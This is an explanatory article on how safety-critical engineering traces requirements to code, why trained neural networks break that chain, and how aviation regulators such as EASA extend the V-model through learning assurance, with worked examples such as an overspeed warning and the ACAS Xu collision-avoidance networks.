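# Traceability and Documentation of Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Critical Engineering

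## The V-model and what traceability is for

In engineering, traceability means recording how the products of a development project depend on one another: which requirement a piece of code implements, where that requirement came from, and which test checks it. Companies that build aircraft, cars and other products whose failure can kill people keep these records so that an outside assessor can see why each part exists and the evidence that it works. A component that learns its behaviour from data fits this practice badly because no engineer wrote its parameters to meet a requirement. Attempts to make such components traceable still take most of their vocabulary from the conventional practice.

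Testing the finished product is not enough once the product is complex. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on certifying aircraft systems, explains that engineers can test a simple system exhaustively or inspect it directly, but an integrated system may have more states than anyone can determine or need more tests than anyone can run. For such systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, meaning planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. Testing also can't practically demonstrate the low failure rates required. A failure condition that would kill several people must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

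### Down and up the V

The V-model is a development scheme that pairs each level of specification with a level of testing. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) divides it into three phases: requirements and design on the descending branch, implementation at the bottom, and verification and validation on the ascending branch.

A speed warning is a small example. The US *Code of Federal Regulations* requires turbine-powered transport aeroplanes to carry a device that sounds a distinctive warning whenever speed exceeds V<sub>MO</sub> by 6 knots or M<sub>MO</sub> by 0.01. V<sub>MO</sub> is the maximum operating speed in knots, and M<sub>MO</sub> is the corresponding limit as a Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound. The device works from air pressure. SAE International's *AS8007 Minimum Safe Performance Over Speed Warning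 Instruments* (2023), an industry standard, allows the device to be inside the air data computer, the unit that calculates speed and altitude.

Suppose a manufacturer implements the warning as software in that computer, for an aircraft with a V<sub>MO</sub> of 340 knots. (All figures from here on are invented, except the two regulatory margins.) The system requirement is for the warning to sound above 346 knots, or above the Mach limit plus 0.01. Under the regulation, the device's production tolerance also may not raise the warning point above the prescribed speed. If the measurement can be wrong by 2 knots, the software has to react at a measured 344 knots, because with a threshold of 346, a device that reads 2 knots low would give no warning at a true speed of 347.

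Engineers next derive high-level requirements from the system requirements. These state what the software must do. In this example, the software must turn the warning on within half a second of measured airspeed passing 344 knots, or of the Mach number passing its own threshold. A programmer could not yet write code from that requirement, because it doesn't specify how often the program should read the airspeed or whether one high reading is enough. Low-level requirements supply these details. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, defines them as requirements from which a programmer can write source code without further information.

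Turning high-level requirements into low-level ones involves design as well as added detail. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) point out in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that engineers can split a requirement into more concrete ones only after splitting the function into smaller functions. In the example, one component might compute airspeed from the pressures, a second might compare it with the limit, and a third might drive the loudspeaker. DO-178C therefore places two documents, the low-level requirements and the software architecture, between the high-level requirements and the code.

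| Level | What engineers write on the way down | What they test on the way up |
|---|---|---|
| System | Sound a distinctive warning above 346 knots or the Mach limit plus 0.01 | System test: on a rig or in flight, the crew hears the warning in time |
| High-level requirement | Turn the warning on within 0.5 seconds of measured airspeed passing 344 knots | Integration test: the assembled software, on the real computer with simulated pressures, reacts within 0.5 seconds |
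| Low-level requirement | Read airspeed every 0.1 seconds; set the warning flag after two consecutive readings above 344 | Unit test: readings of 343, 345, 345 set the flag; readings of 343, 345, 343 do not |
| Code | A function that compares readings with the limit | |

Each test takes its expected result from the document on the same level. If testers derived expected results from the code, the tests would only confirm what the code already does. Testing from the bottom level up also makes faults easier to locate, since a failed unit test points to one function, whereas a silent loudspeaker in a system test could result from a fault anywhere between the pressure sensor and the cockpit.

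### Trace links

A trace link is a recorded connection between two development artefacts, such as a requirement and the code or test that answers it. Aravantinos and Diehl describe the typical link from code to requirement as a comment just above a function that gives the requirement's identifier. An engineer usually adds the comment by hand. Tracing is bidirectional when engineers can follow the links from each requirement to the code and tests, and from each piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it, with each direction exposing different faults.

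A reviewer who traces upward from the code to the requirements may find code that no requirement justifies. For example, the warning function might contain a branch, left over from a test build, that mutes the sound for ten seconds after a button press. Aravantinos and Diehl note that code which engineers fail to trace may be unnecessary or, worse, introduce unwanted functionality. Requirement-based tests could easily miss the mute branch because no requirement would lead a tester to press the button.

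A reviewer who traces the requirements down to the code may find one that no code implements. For example, a team could forget the Mach half of the speed warning, which matters at high altitude, where an aircraft can reach its Mach limit while its indicated airspeed is still well below 340 knots. If nobody wrote a low-level requirement for it, nobody wrote a unit test for it either, and every unit test passes. The reviewer can still find the omission because the high-level requirement has no link to a low-level one.

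A gap on the upward path is sometimes legitimate. The rule requiring two consecutive readings does not trace to a higher requirement; an engineer added it so that a single noisy measurement would not set off the alarm. In DO-178C, this is called a derived requirement. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, explains that developers must pass derived requirements back to the people responsible for system safety, who analyse how those requirements might affect the aircraft. Here they would assess whether a delay of up to 0.2 seconds is tolerable.

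A trace does not prove that the code meets the requirement. A programmer can type the right identifier above a function that compares airspeed with 354 instead of 344, and the link will look complete. The link records that someone connected the two artefacts and took the code to be justified. Aravantinos and Diehl describe traces as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, one that at least makes people think about a justification. Evidence that the justification holds has to come from review, analysis and tests. The link helps the reviewer find which requirement to compare with which function.

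DO-178C does not require a team to treat the V as a waterfall, finishing each stage before it starts the next. A team may draft requirements, write code, and go back to the requirements, so long as it can justify at the end that the final artefacts cohere. It could even add every trace at the last moment, though Aravantinos and Diehl advise against it. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study that reconstructed the reasoning implicit in DO-178C, Holloway and Graydon (2018) found that the activities DO-178C describes are only suggestions. An applicant has to meet the objectives, but may propose other ways to meet them. Holloway and Graydon also explain that change control and change review make iteration workable, because without them a team would have to repeat each stage in full whenever a defect forced a change.

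### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a product meets its requirements, and validation means checking that the requirements were right. The FAA asks developers to do both, validating that the requirements are complete and correct and verifying that the design meets them. The National Academies put the emphasis of validation slightly differently, on whether the finished system is fit for its purpose.

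The difference shows if an engineer forgets the 2-knot tolerance and copies 346 into the high-level requirement. The low-level requirements, code and tests then all use 346. Every trace link is in place and verification succeeds, but on some aircraft the warning comes too late. More generally, Holloway and Graydon point out that software might satisfy its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail to perform its intended function if those requirements do not properly refine the system requirements above them.

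Whether a requirement is right also depends on where and when people will use the product. The operational design domain (ODD) of a component or system is the stated set of conditions under which it is meant to work. The National Academies give the example of a driving system intended only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. Aviation has long had something similar. The FAA expects equipment to function throughout the normal operating envelope in the aircraft's flight manual, and in the turbulence, lightning and precipitation that can reasonably be expected in flight.

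### Assurance levels and the main standards

The worse a failure would be, the more of this work a developer must do. In aviation, a safety assessment first sorts failure conditions by severity, and the worst condition that a piece of software could contribute to sets its assurance level.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
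| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins; serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins; possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or extra crew workload | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
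| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

These probabilities apply to failure conditions, not to mistakes in code. The FAA distinguishes between a failure, in which something stops working as intended, and an error, such as a mistake in a requirement, which may cause a failure. Development assurance deals with errors, and its level determines how rigorous it must be.

SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the aircraft and its systems. Its practices include validating requirements and verifying the design implementation. For software development, it refers readers to DO-178C.

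DO-178C sets objectives for airborne software, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their software's level. Holloway counts 71 at Level A and 69 at Level B; Level E has none. At Level D, high-level requirements must comply with and trace to the system requirements, and the executable program must comply with the high-level requirements. Objectives for low-level requirements begin at Level C, so the most detailed tracing is compulsory only when a failure would be at least major. Level B adds independence for a number of checks, which means that someone other than the author carries them out. It also adds decision coverage, a measure of whether the tests have exercised each decision in the code both ways. In a preliminary sorting of the 71 Level A objectives, Holloway placed 21 in the direct argument that the software is correct, 36 in the argument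 for having confidence in that conclusion, and 14 as context.

All of this concerns correctness. According to Holloway, DO-178C connects correctness to safety by assuming that if the system safety process has given the software the right requirements, software that meets them will not contribute to unsafe conditions. The standard leaves it to others to ensure that the requirements are right.

ISO 26262 is the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Its part on software runs from software safety requirements through architectural design and unit implementation to unit verification, integration and testing of the embedded software (ISO, 2018), which is the V again. ISO confirmed that edition in 2024 and is developing a revision. The standard requires each phase to deliver documents called "work products". *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak,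 Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) explains that a developer must either provide all of them or argue why one is unnecessary. The standard's safety levels are called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs). Engineers assign them by estimating the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation, and how well people could control it, according to a handbook from the engineering-software company Ansys (2022). The letters run in the opposite order from aviation's, so ASIL D is the most demanding. LDRA's *ISO 26262*, a guide from a maker of software-testing tools, gives automatic braking as an example of ASIL D.

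### The artefacts of supervised learning

Supervised learning produces a program by fitting a function to examples, and it has its own artefacts. The Aravantinos and Diehl paper lists them for deep neural networks, the layered models that dominate computer vision.

First comes a data set. It holds inputs, such as street images, and labels, the outputs that people want for those inputs, such as boxes around the pedestrians. An engineer then designs an architecture, the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output. The operations contain adjustable numbers called weights. Write f(x, w) for the output that the architecture gives for input x with weights w. The engineer also chooses a loss function ℓ, which returns a larger number the further an output lies from its label y. Training searches for weights that make the average loss over the N training examples small:

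L(w) = (1/N) · [ℓ(f(x₁, w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(x_N, w), y_N)]

The training software does this in many small steps, each of which shifts the weights in a direction that should lower L. Training changes only the weights, not the code the engineer wrote. The final weights depend on the data, the architecture, and what Aravantinos and Diehl call the learning configuration: the loss function, settings such as step size, the random seeds, and the software and hardware versions. Together, these should uniquely determine the trained model.

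Engineers divide the labelled data into three parts before training. The training set supplies the examples in the formula. Engineers use the validation set to compare versions of the model, then change the architecture or the configuration and train again. If a team tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score is partly due to chance and overstates how well the model will perform on new data. The team therefore holds back a test set and uses it only when it plans no more changes.

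"Validation" means something very different in machine learning than in safety engineering, and Aravantinos and Diehl remark that the two fields use their terms in almost opposite ways. A machine-learning engineer who says that a model passed validation may mean only that it scored well on images outside the training set. A safety assessor could take the same sentence to mean that someone had checked whether the model's intended function was the right one.

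## Why a learned model breaks the chain from requirement to code

In the speed-warning example, an engineer could point to the comparison with 344 knots and name the requirement that put it there. A trained network contains no such line. Engineers had touched on the problem as early as 1996, in a set of requirements for a standard on neural networks in safety-critical applications, but Aravantinos and Diehl gave the first full statement of why the links fail. Their argument has four steps:

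1. Code traces to a high-level requirement through low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them.
2. Developers use learning when they cannot break a function down that far.
3. Nobody can read the resulting weights as answers to particular requirements.
4. The usual trace links therefore have nothing to attach to, since one end lacks a low-level requirement and the other lacks readable code.

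Suppose a high-level requirement is that the software must detect pedestrians in a camera image. An engineer who tries to refine it might begin with an upright shape, a head and two legs. Those rules miss a person in a wheelchair and a child half hidden by a parked car, and they accept some shop mannequins. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that if engineers could split such a problem into subproblems, they could program the subproblems by hand and would not need a network. Engineers in computer vision tried this for decades before networks outperformed their hand-written programs. On this account, the difficulty comes more from the functions people give to networks than from the networks themselves.

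Software could identify the training examples that most influenced a given weight and record them as a trace. Aravantinos and Diehl reject this idea because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron, one of the units that make up a network's layers. A reviewer who followed such a link would not understand what it connected.

### What takes the place of the missing documents

Aravantinos and Diehl took each conventional artefact and looked for what plays the same role in a project that uses a neural network.

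| Conventional artefact | Counterpart for a neural network |
|---|---|
| System requirements, high-level requirements | The same |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Inference architecture and weights |
| Executable code | The same |
| Tests against high-level requirements | Validation and test sets |
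| Tests against low-level requirements | None |

The inference architecture is the one that runs in the finished product. It can differ slightly from the training architecture, which may include extra operations such as dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network).

The substitution rests on the DO-178C definition. If low-level requirements are whatever a programmer needs to write the code, their counterpart is whatever the training software needs to produce the weights. But reviewers also use low-level requirements to learn what the code should do. "Set the warning flag after two consecutive readings above 344" serves both purposes, while a training step size of 0.001 serves only the first, because nobody can judge it right or wrong against a high-level requirement. The training data do specify correct outputs, but only for the examples they contain.

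One reviewer made a similar objection when SAFECOMP 2019, a computer safety conference, rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper. They had proposed a domain coverage model, a breakdown of the operating domain that would connect requirements to individual training examples. The reviewer said this gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its requirements. Some of the new links are still useful and easy to make. For instance, a project can record which version of the data set produced which weights, and Aravantinos and Diehl note that teams easily lose track of this. For decisions that engineers reach by trial and error, the paper suggests tracing each version of the network to the one before it.

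Other researchers have tried to stay closer to DO-178C by treating the trained model as the low-level requirements. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concedes that a learned model cannot meet the standard's traceability objectives. This does not matter at Level D, where DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements, so the first step of the argument is too general.

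*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) applies the same approach to Level C, for a system that classifies runway signs. It treats the trained networks as both the low-level requirements and the architecture, and uses tests of the networks as evidence that these "requirements" comply with the high-level ones. In a conventional project, a reviewer can read a low-level requirement and object to it before anyone writes code. Here the reviewer has only test results, so the gap remains, but it now lies between the high-level and low-level requirements.

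### Functions with a known answer

Developers sometimes train a network to imitate a function they can already compute exactly. The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For a grid of possible encounters between two aircraft, its designers calculated in advance the expected penalty for each instruction the system could give, and stored the results in tables. The horizontal tables include five instructions: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is one table for each previous instruction, and that each covers nearly 90 million encounter states.

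The tables take up several gigabytes, which is too much for typical avionics. *Reluplex* (2017), a paper on proving properties of neural networks, describes how developers turned to networks to save memory and ended up with an array of 45. The developers already had a specification, because the tables give the right instruction for every state on the grid and a programmer can implement them directly.

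Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, used the table in this way. They worked with simplified open-source versions of the system, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. After training, the networks gave the same instruction as the tables at 99.65% of the roughly 2.2 million grid points in the horizontal version and 97.77% of the roughly 36 million in the vertical one. Christensen and colleagues stored the exceptions in a smaller table, which the software checks before it uses the network, so the combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point. A less accurate network would need a larger table of exceptions, but the combined system would be just as correct.

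Christensen and colleagues used the same complete data set for training, validation and testing. This would normally invalidate the result, but it does not here because the grid contains no unseen cases.

The guarantee applies only at the grid points. A real encounter usually falls between them, and the software rounds it to the nearest one. Christensen and colleagues leave a proof for the continuous space to future work. They report that an earlier study proved agreement over whole regions of that space, but only for one time value and one pair of aircraft speeds. Size is another obstacle, since the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for each of their horizontal networks.

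A network that runs without a stored table can behave unexpectedly between the points engineers have checked. *Reluplex* therefore argues that the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work could not rule out faults in a network. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, instead calculated bounds on the network's outputs over ranges of inputs, then worked out every way an encounter could unfold. Their guarantees assume limits on how the aircraft can move, and relaxing those limits could lead to unsafe encounters.

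Comparing networks with an exact reference also reveals errors that an average would hide. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the original 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables on 92% to 99% of states where the table entry was "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of states where it was a manoeuvre. States that need no action are numerous and easy to learn, so a single accuracy figure would have been much higher than the networks' accuracy in a developing collision.

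Boniol and colleagues then used no learning and encoded the tables as binary decision diagrams, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and store identical branches only once. The diagrams take much less memory than the tables and give exactly the same instructions. So for ACAS Xu, learning was one way to compress a function that engineers had already fully specified.

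Surrogates for physics simulations, which are fast approximations of slow programs, are a less complete exception. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) describes a surrogate for an aircraft simulation with six inputs and one output. During flight, the aircraft compares the output with a threshold to decide whether to launch an action. The developers could get the true output for any input by running the original code, and did so for 300,000 inputs. They could not run it on every possible input because the inputs are continuous.

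The true output never falls as the inputs rise, so its value at the upper corner of a grid cell is an upper bound for the whole cell. This makes it possible to guarantee that a surrogate never underestimates the true output. With such a surrogate, the aircraft starts the action less often than it could, but only when the action is safe.

The acceptable error may also depend on the other errors in the calculation. *Accelerating hypersonic reentry simulations using deep learning-based hybridization (with guarantees)* (2022) replaced the chemistry code in an atmospheric re-entry simulation with a neural network, which made the simulation 18.7 times faster. In the test case, the network's error was negligible compared with the errors from uncertain physical parameters and from dividing space into cells. Measuring the network's error requires the original code, because its output is the reference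 answer.

| Function | What gives the right output | Where engineers can check the network |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu table | The table entry | Every grid point |
| Physics simulation | The original code | Any input they choose, but not all inputs |
| Pedestrian detection | A person's label | Images that someone has collected and labelled |

No program, however slow, can find the pedestrians in every image, so engineers have no such program to check a pedestrian-detection network against. They rely instead on people who draw boxes on pictures, and the National Academies point out that these people leave boxes out, misplace them and choose wrong labels. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so a specification made of examples is always incomplete. Safety then depends on the network behaving sensibly between the examples, an assumption that the National Academies call inherently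 difficult for some learning algorithms.

Engineers therefore cannot decompose the function for perception, but they can for compressed tables and surrogates. Even in the ACAS Xu case, nobody can say which table entries a particular weight serves. That link is unnecessary at the grid points because the exhaustive comparison shows that the network and the stored exceptions together do what the table requires and nothing else.

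### Code that nobody reads

Engineers already accept code that reviewers seldom read line by line. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, and a code generator may turn a diagram of a control system into source code. Aravantinos and Diehl acknowledge that a learned network resembles this generated code, and say that engineers cannot trust code generators without an argument either. They add that a person could still understand conventionally generated code by inspecting it, but could not understand a network this way.

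Tool qualification can make the readability of code less important, because it can supply an assurance argument that does not depend on people reading the code. DO-178C requires qualification when a tool replaces part of the development process and nobody verifies its output. The developer must specify what the tool does and provide evidence that it does so. For example, a diagram block that compares airspeed with 344 has a fixed meaning, and a qualified generator preserves that meaning in the code. A reviewer can then check the diagram against the requirement without reading the code. If a project does not qualify its compiler, it can test the compiled program against human-readable requirements.

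Training has no readable input whose meaning the tool could preserve. A developer could qualify the training software by showing that it calculates the loss correctly and follows the learning configuration, which would rule out some faults. But the software only works to lower the average loss on the examples, and a network can achieve a low loss for the wrong reason. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Training software can produce such a result without malfunctioning. With ACAS Xu, by contrast, engineers can compare the result of each training run with the complete table, so they do not have to trust the training software.

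AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by an aerospace research consortium whose project members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, explains why a reviewer cannot trace a network's weights and connections back to requirements. Engineers can extract them all, but the numbers do not describe the intended behaviour. Tracing code back to requirements exposed the forgotten mute branch in the speed warning. Without that step, it is difficult to show that a network has no unintended function.

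Interpretability research, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, has so far helped more with validation than with tracing. In 2025 the National Academies called for learned components that can show engineers which input variables or parts of an image were responsible for a prediction. An engineer could use this capability to discover that the bear detector was relying on snow. Engineers can also find such shortcuts by changing the background and running the network again. The National Academies say that explanation methods still need to improve before engineers can test adequately for these shortcuts.

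An upward trace has to cover every part of the program and reveal the parts that no requirement justifies, so even a good explanation of one prediction would not be enough. The 2026 studies of ACAS Xu obtained their guarantees without interpreting any weights. Christensen and colleagues compared outputs, and Boniol and colleagues replaced the network.

### How standards bodies describe the gap

In 2021 a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that develops aviation standards, published aviation's official statement of concerns under two numbers, AIR6988 and ER-022. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews existing software, hardware and systems standards and assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine-learning development. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement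 of concerns* (2021) presents the same work as a gap analysis of how and why the existing standards "cannot be reliably used".

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the committee's presentation to the FAA, summarises the gap. In conventional engineering, people design software for other people to understand and audit, and the source code traces to functional requirements. With machine learning, people cannot directly understand the model's complex design, and the machine-developed low-level design does not trace directly to functional needs. This closely matches Aravantinos and Diehl's account, and the committee still presented it as the industry consensus in August 2025.

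The National Academies explain that a conventional component has a written functional specification, while the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples. They conclude that developers need to specify how much data to collect and how the data must vary. Earlier, in 2020, AVSI found that a training set was not an adequate substitute for a specification, because the set may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the component will meet. The two positions are compatible if the National Academies are describing what developers use as a specification and AVSI is judging whether it is adequate. Both call for more research, and the National Academies also want a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering.

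### Whether the V-model survives

In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote paper on software assurance, Shaw (2026) reports that Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, argued in an April 2026 seminar that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. Shaw agrees that a statistical foundation cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. She also notes that the stages of the V often belong to different suppliers, who rely on precise specifications from one another. Labelled images give a supplier much less basis for holding the others to account than a specification does.

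The abstract of Koopman's *Embodied AI Safety* more cautiously describes a "huge disruption" to traditional approaches to computer-based safety and proposes reimagining safety engineering in response. A contributor to *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, a 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, went further than either, writing that existing standards do not apply at all where AI is part of a control system. The contributor's reason was that IEC 61508, a general functional-safety standard, assumes that developers can produce complete, correct and unambiguous requirements.

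A network whose weights no longer change can be as repeatable as other software, and the joint committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But the network is still probabilistic in a way that is a serious problem for the V, because engineers usually have to estimate its correctness across the operating domain from a sample. Aravantinos and Diehl accept that a network will not pass every test, whereas a team would normally have to fix the speed warning if it failed one. A high-level requirement can allow for this by setting a maximum error rate, which testers can measure. But engineers cannot refine that requirement into smaller ones for individual weights, so the V loses its lowest level of specification and the tests based on it.

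The chain may still hold at the levels above the learned model. The National Academies say that the V-model needs to change, yet they keep its three phases and fit data collection and training into them. SAE International and EUROCAE say that their draft standard leaves existing system-level standards unchanged. The draft introduces the machine-learning constituent, a unit of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers develop the aircraft and its systems conventionally down to that unit and follow a new process inside it.

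AVSI's report gives a reason to doubt that a boundary can contain the whole problem. System designers often run the same software on several independent computers so that the function survives a hardware failure. This protects the aircraft only if the software is correct, because every copy will make the same mistake. Designers have been able to assume it is correct because of detailed assurance work, which learning undermines. AVSI concludes that they may need to adapt their redundancy strategies for systems that contain learned models. The joint committee has limited the first issue of its standard to functions at Level C and below.

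## Learning assurance: how regulators have extended the V-model

Nobody can trace a network's weights to individual requirements, so aviation regulators look at how a team produced the model and how the finished model behaves. In Europe, this work is called learning assurance.

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its *Concept Paper* for companies seeking approval of machine-learning products. The paper defines learning assurance as all the planned and systematic actions a developer uses to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The corrections must ensure that the machine-learning constituent, the unit containing the model, satisfies its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and has sufficient generalisation and robustness.

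Much of this wording comes from conventional development assurance, which deals with mistakes in requirements, design and code. In a learning process, the mistake may be a box drawn around the wrong part of an image, a training set with no images of rain, or a loss function that measures the wrong thing.

The end of the definition is also new. A network will get some inputs wrong, so its developer has to state a level of performance in advance. Generalisation is the ability to perform well on inputs outside the training data, and robustness is the ability to keep performing in adverse conditions.

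Code coverage, the usual measure of whether testing is sufficient, also stops working for neural networks. In the speed-warning code, decision coverage can reveal a branch that no test has exercised. A network has no such branches, and every input activates all its neurons to some degree. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage.

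EASA describes learning assurance as an extension of development assurance and still expects a requirements-based approach for the whole system. It adds new methods only for the design layers that depend on learning.

### The machine-learning constituent

The new methods start to apply at the level of the constituent. For example, a hypothetical camera system that outlines the runway on a pilot's display during approach could have three parts. One piece of software crops and rescales the camera image. A network then marks the four corners of the runway in pixel coordinates. A third program converts those coordinates into angles and discards shapes that no runway could have. In aviation, each of these is an "item", a piece of hardware or software with defined interfaces, and EASA would treat the three together as one constituent.

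Suppose the system requirement is for the outline to lie within 0.2 degrees of the real runway in at least 99% of images. Engineers can't test the network alone against this requirement, because its output is in pixels and the last program may discard some of its results. The requirement applies to the constituent as a whole. System engineers can refine their requirements down to the constituent in the ordinary way, and the safety assessment can give it an assurance level. To build the constituent, the team collects data and trains the network, then gives the system engineers a part they can test and install like any other.

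Aviation has added a layer like this before. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this one to the guidelines for integrated modular avionics, in which several aircraft functions share the same computers.

Until it has more experience with machine learning, EASA does not allow items within a constituent to have a lower assurance level than the function they support. Items in a conventional system may sometimes have a lower level, for instance because an independent backup exists.

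The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE draws the boundary more flexibly in its draft standard, where a constituent can contain several items or be only part of one. A manufacturer could then add a small model to an existing program and apply the new process only to that part.

### Around the W

EASA draws the process as a W, made up of a V for learning and a V for implementation. Developers of the conventional parts follow an ordinary V at the same time.

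| Step | What it leaves behind | What engineers trace this to |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements for the constituent; parameters and ranges of its ODD | System requirements; operating conditions of the system |
| Data management | Training, validation and test sets | The ODD, data quality requirements and original sources |
| Learning management | Description of the architecture; settings and targets for training | Performance requirements for the constituent |
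| Training | Weights, training curves and validation scores | The data sets and the settings |
| Learning verification | Test results; final description of the model | Requirements for the constituent; targets for training |
| Implementation | Executable model for the aircraft's computer | Final description of the model |
| Integration | Test results from the aircraft's hardware | Requirements for the constituent; earlier test results |

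Under EASA's objective DA-01, the applicant writes a plan describing how it will carry out each step and how the process will fit with conventional development assurance. Under DA-02, the applicant writes the constituent's requirements, starting from those that the system engineers have allocated to it. These requirements cover safety, security, function, operation, interfaces and monitoring, so that the constituent can detect inputs from outside the conditions it was designed for.

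DA-03 concerns those conditions. EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system works and reserves "ODD" for the constituent. The applicant lists the parameters of the ODD and traces them, where possible, to those of the operational domain. In the runway example, the system might operate in visibility of 3 km or more, while the network works reliably only from 5 km. EASA permits the ODD to be narrower than the operational domain in this way. The trace shows engineers the gap between 3 and 5 km, where the system has to remove the outline or obtain it another way.

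Some ODD parameters have no counterpart at system level. EASA's examples include camera contrast and blur caused by vibration. An aircraft designer would have no reason to mention blur before someone chose to use a camera and a network. Such parameters are derived requirements, like the rule of two consecutive readings in the speed warning, so the applicant must validate them and pass them to the people responsible for system safety. EASA also expects derived requirements from the data and learning steps, including the choice of architecture and training settings. Much of what a team documents in the W therefore can't be traced to a higher-level requirement and depends on a safety specialist's review.

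An omitted parameter is harder to find than an untraced one. If nobody lists standing water on the runway, nobody collects pictures of it or tests it, yet every link in the table can still be complete. A reviewer could find the speed warning's forgotten Mach limit by starting from the high-level requirement, but there may be no such requirement for an omitted parameter. To find these omissions, EASA's approach is to have subject-matter experts review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another.

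The team then collects data to match the ODD, divides them into three sets, and records the sources of each set.

In learning management, the applicant commits to decisions before formal training begins. Objective LM-02 covers, among other things, the model family, the learning algorithm, the initial weights, the training hardware and software, and the performance expected on each data set. It also requires an explanation of how the loss function relates to the performance metrics. This is one of the few points in the W where an engineer must connect a design decision in the learning process to a system requirement. For the runway network, the team would have to explain why lowering an average error in pixels should keep 99% of outlines within 0.2 degrees. Lowering the average may well not achieve this, because the largest errors can grow even as the average falls.

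EASA requires applicants to qualify their training environment only if they want credit for it (LM-03). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers applicants to rely on that environment as little as possible and concentrate the evidence on the fixed model it produces.

Training produces records of how the loss fell and evidence that the team could repeat the process. Learning verification uses the test set. The team measures performance, checks that small disturbances of the input do not change the output much, and tries inputs from adverse conditions and from outside the ODD. LM-10 requires tests based on the requirements and an analysis to confirm that the tests cover every requirement. If poor results lead the team to change the data or settings, it may need a new test set because the old one has influenced the design.

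The learning V ends with a description of the final model, which programmers use to implement it. From there the developer can largely follow DO-178C, treating the description as low-level requirements, much as in the runway-sign project. The applicant must also verify that converting the model for the aircraft's computer has not adversely altered the model's properties, and must repeat the performance tests on the converted model.

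Before closing the process, the applicant checks the verification itself, including whether the performance tests have covered all pairs of ODD parameters. Suppose the runway ODD has ten parameters, each divided into five bands. There are 45 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations each, so testers must cover 1,125 combinations, compared with almost 10 million for all ten parameters together. But the tests could cover every pair and still miss combinations of three, such as fog, a low sun and a wet runway together.

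### What the objectives leave open

The W-shaped process does not link individual weights to requirements. Engineers instead trace what goes into training and test the trained model. EASA acknowledges that it may not be possible to open the "AI black box" far enough to satisfy every objective, and a separate part of its framework covers how to reduce the remaining risk. It also warns that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives.

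LM-04 is probably the clearest case. It asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model could perform in operation than in development. Write E<sub>in</sub> for the error rate on the training data and E<sub>out</sub> for the expected error rate in operation. The applicant needs a statement of this form:

P(|E<sub>out</sub> − E<sub>in</sub>| < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest difference the applicant will tolerate, and δ is the probability that an unlucky choice of training data makes the statement false. Statistical learning theory provides such limits. A well-known one in EASA's guidance is

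ε = √( [d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)] / N )

where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model family is. (It is the largest number of examples that the family could label in every possible way.)

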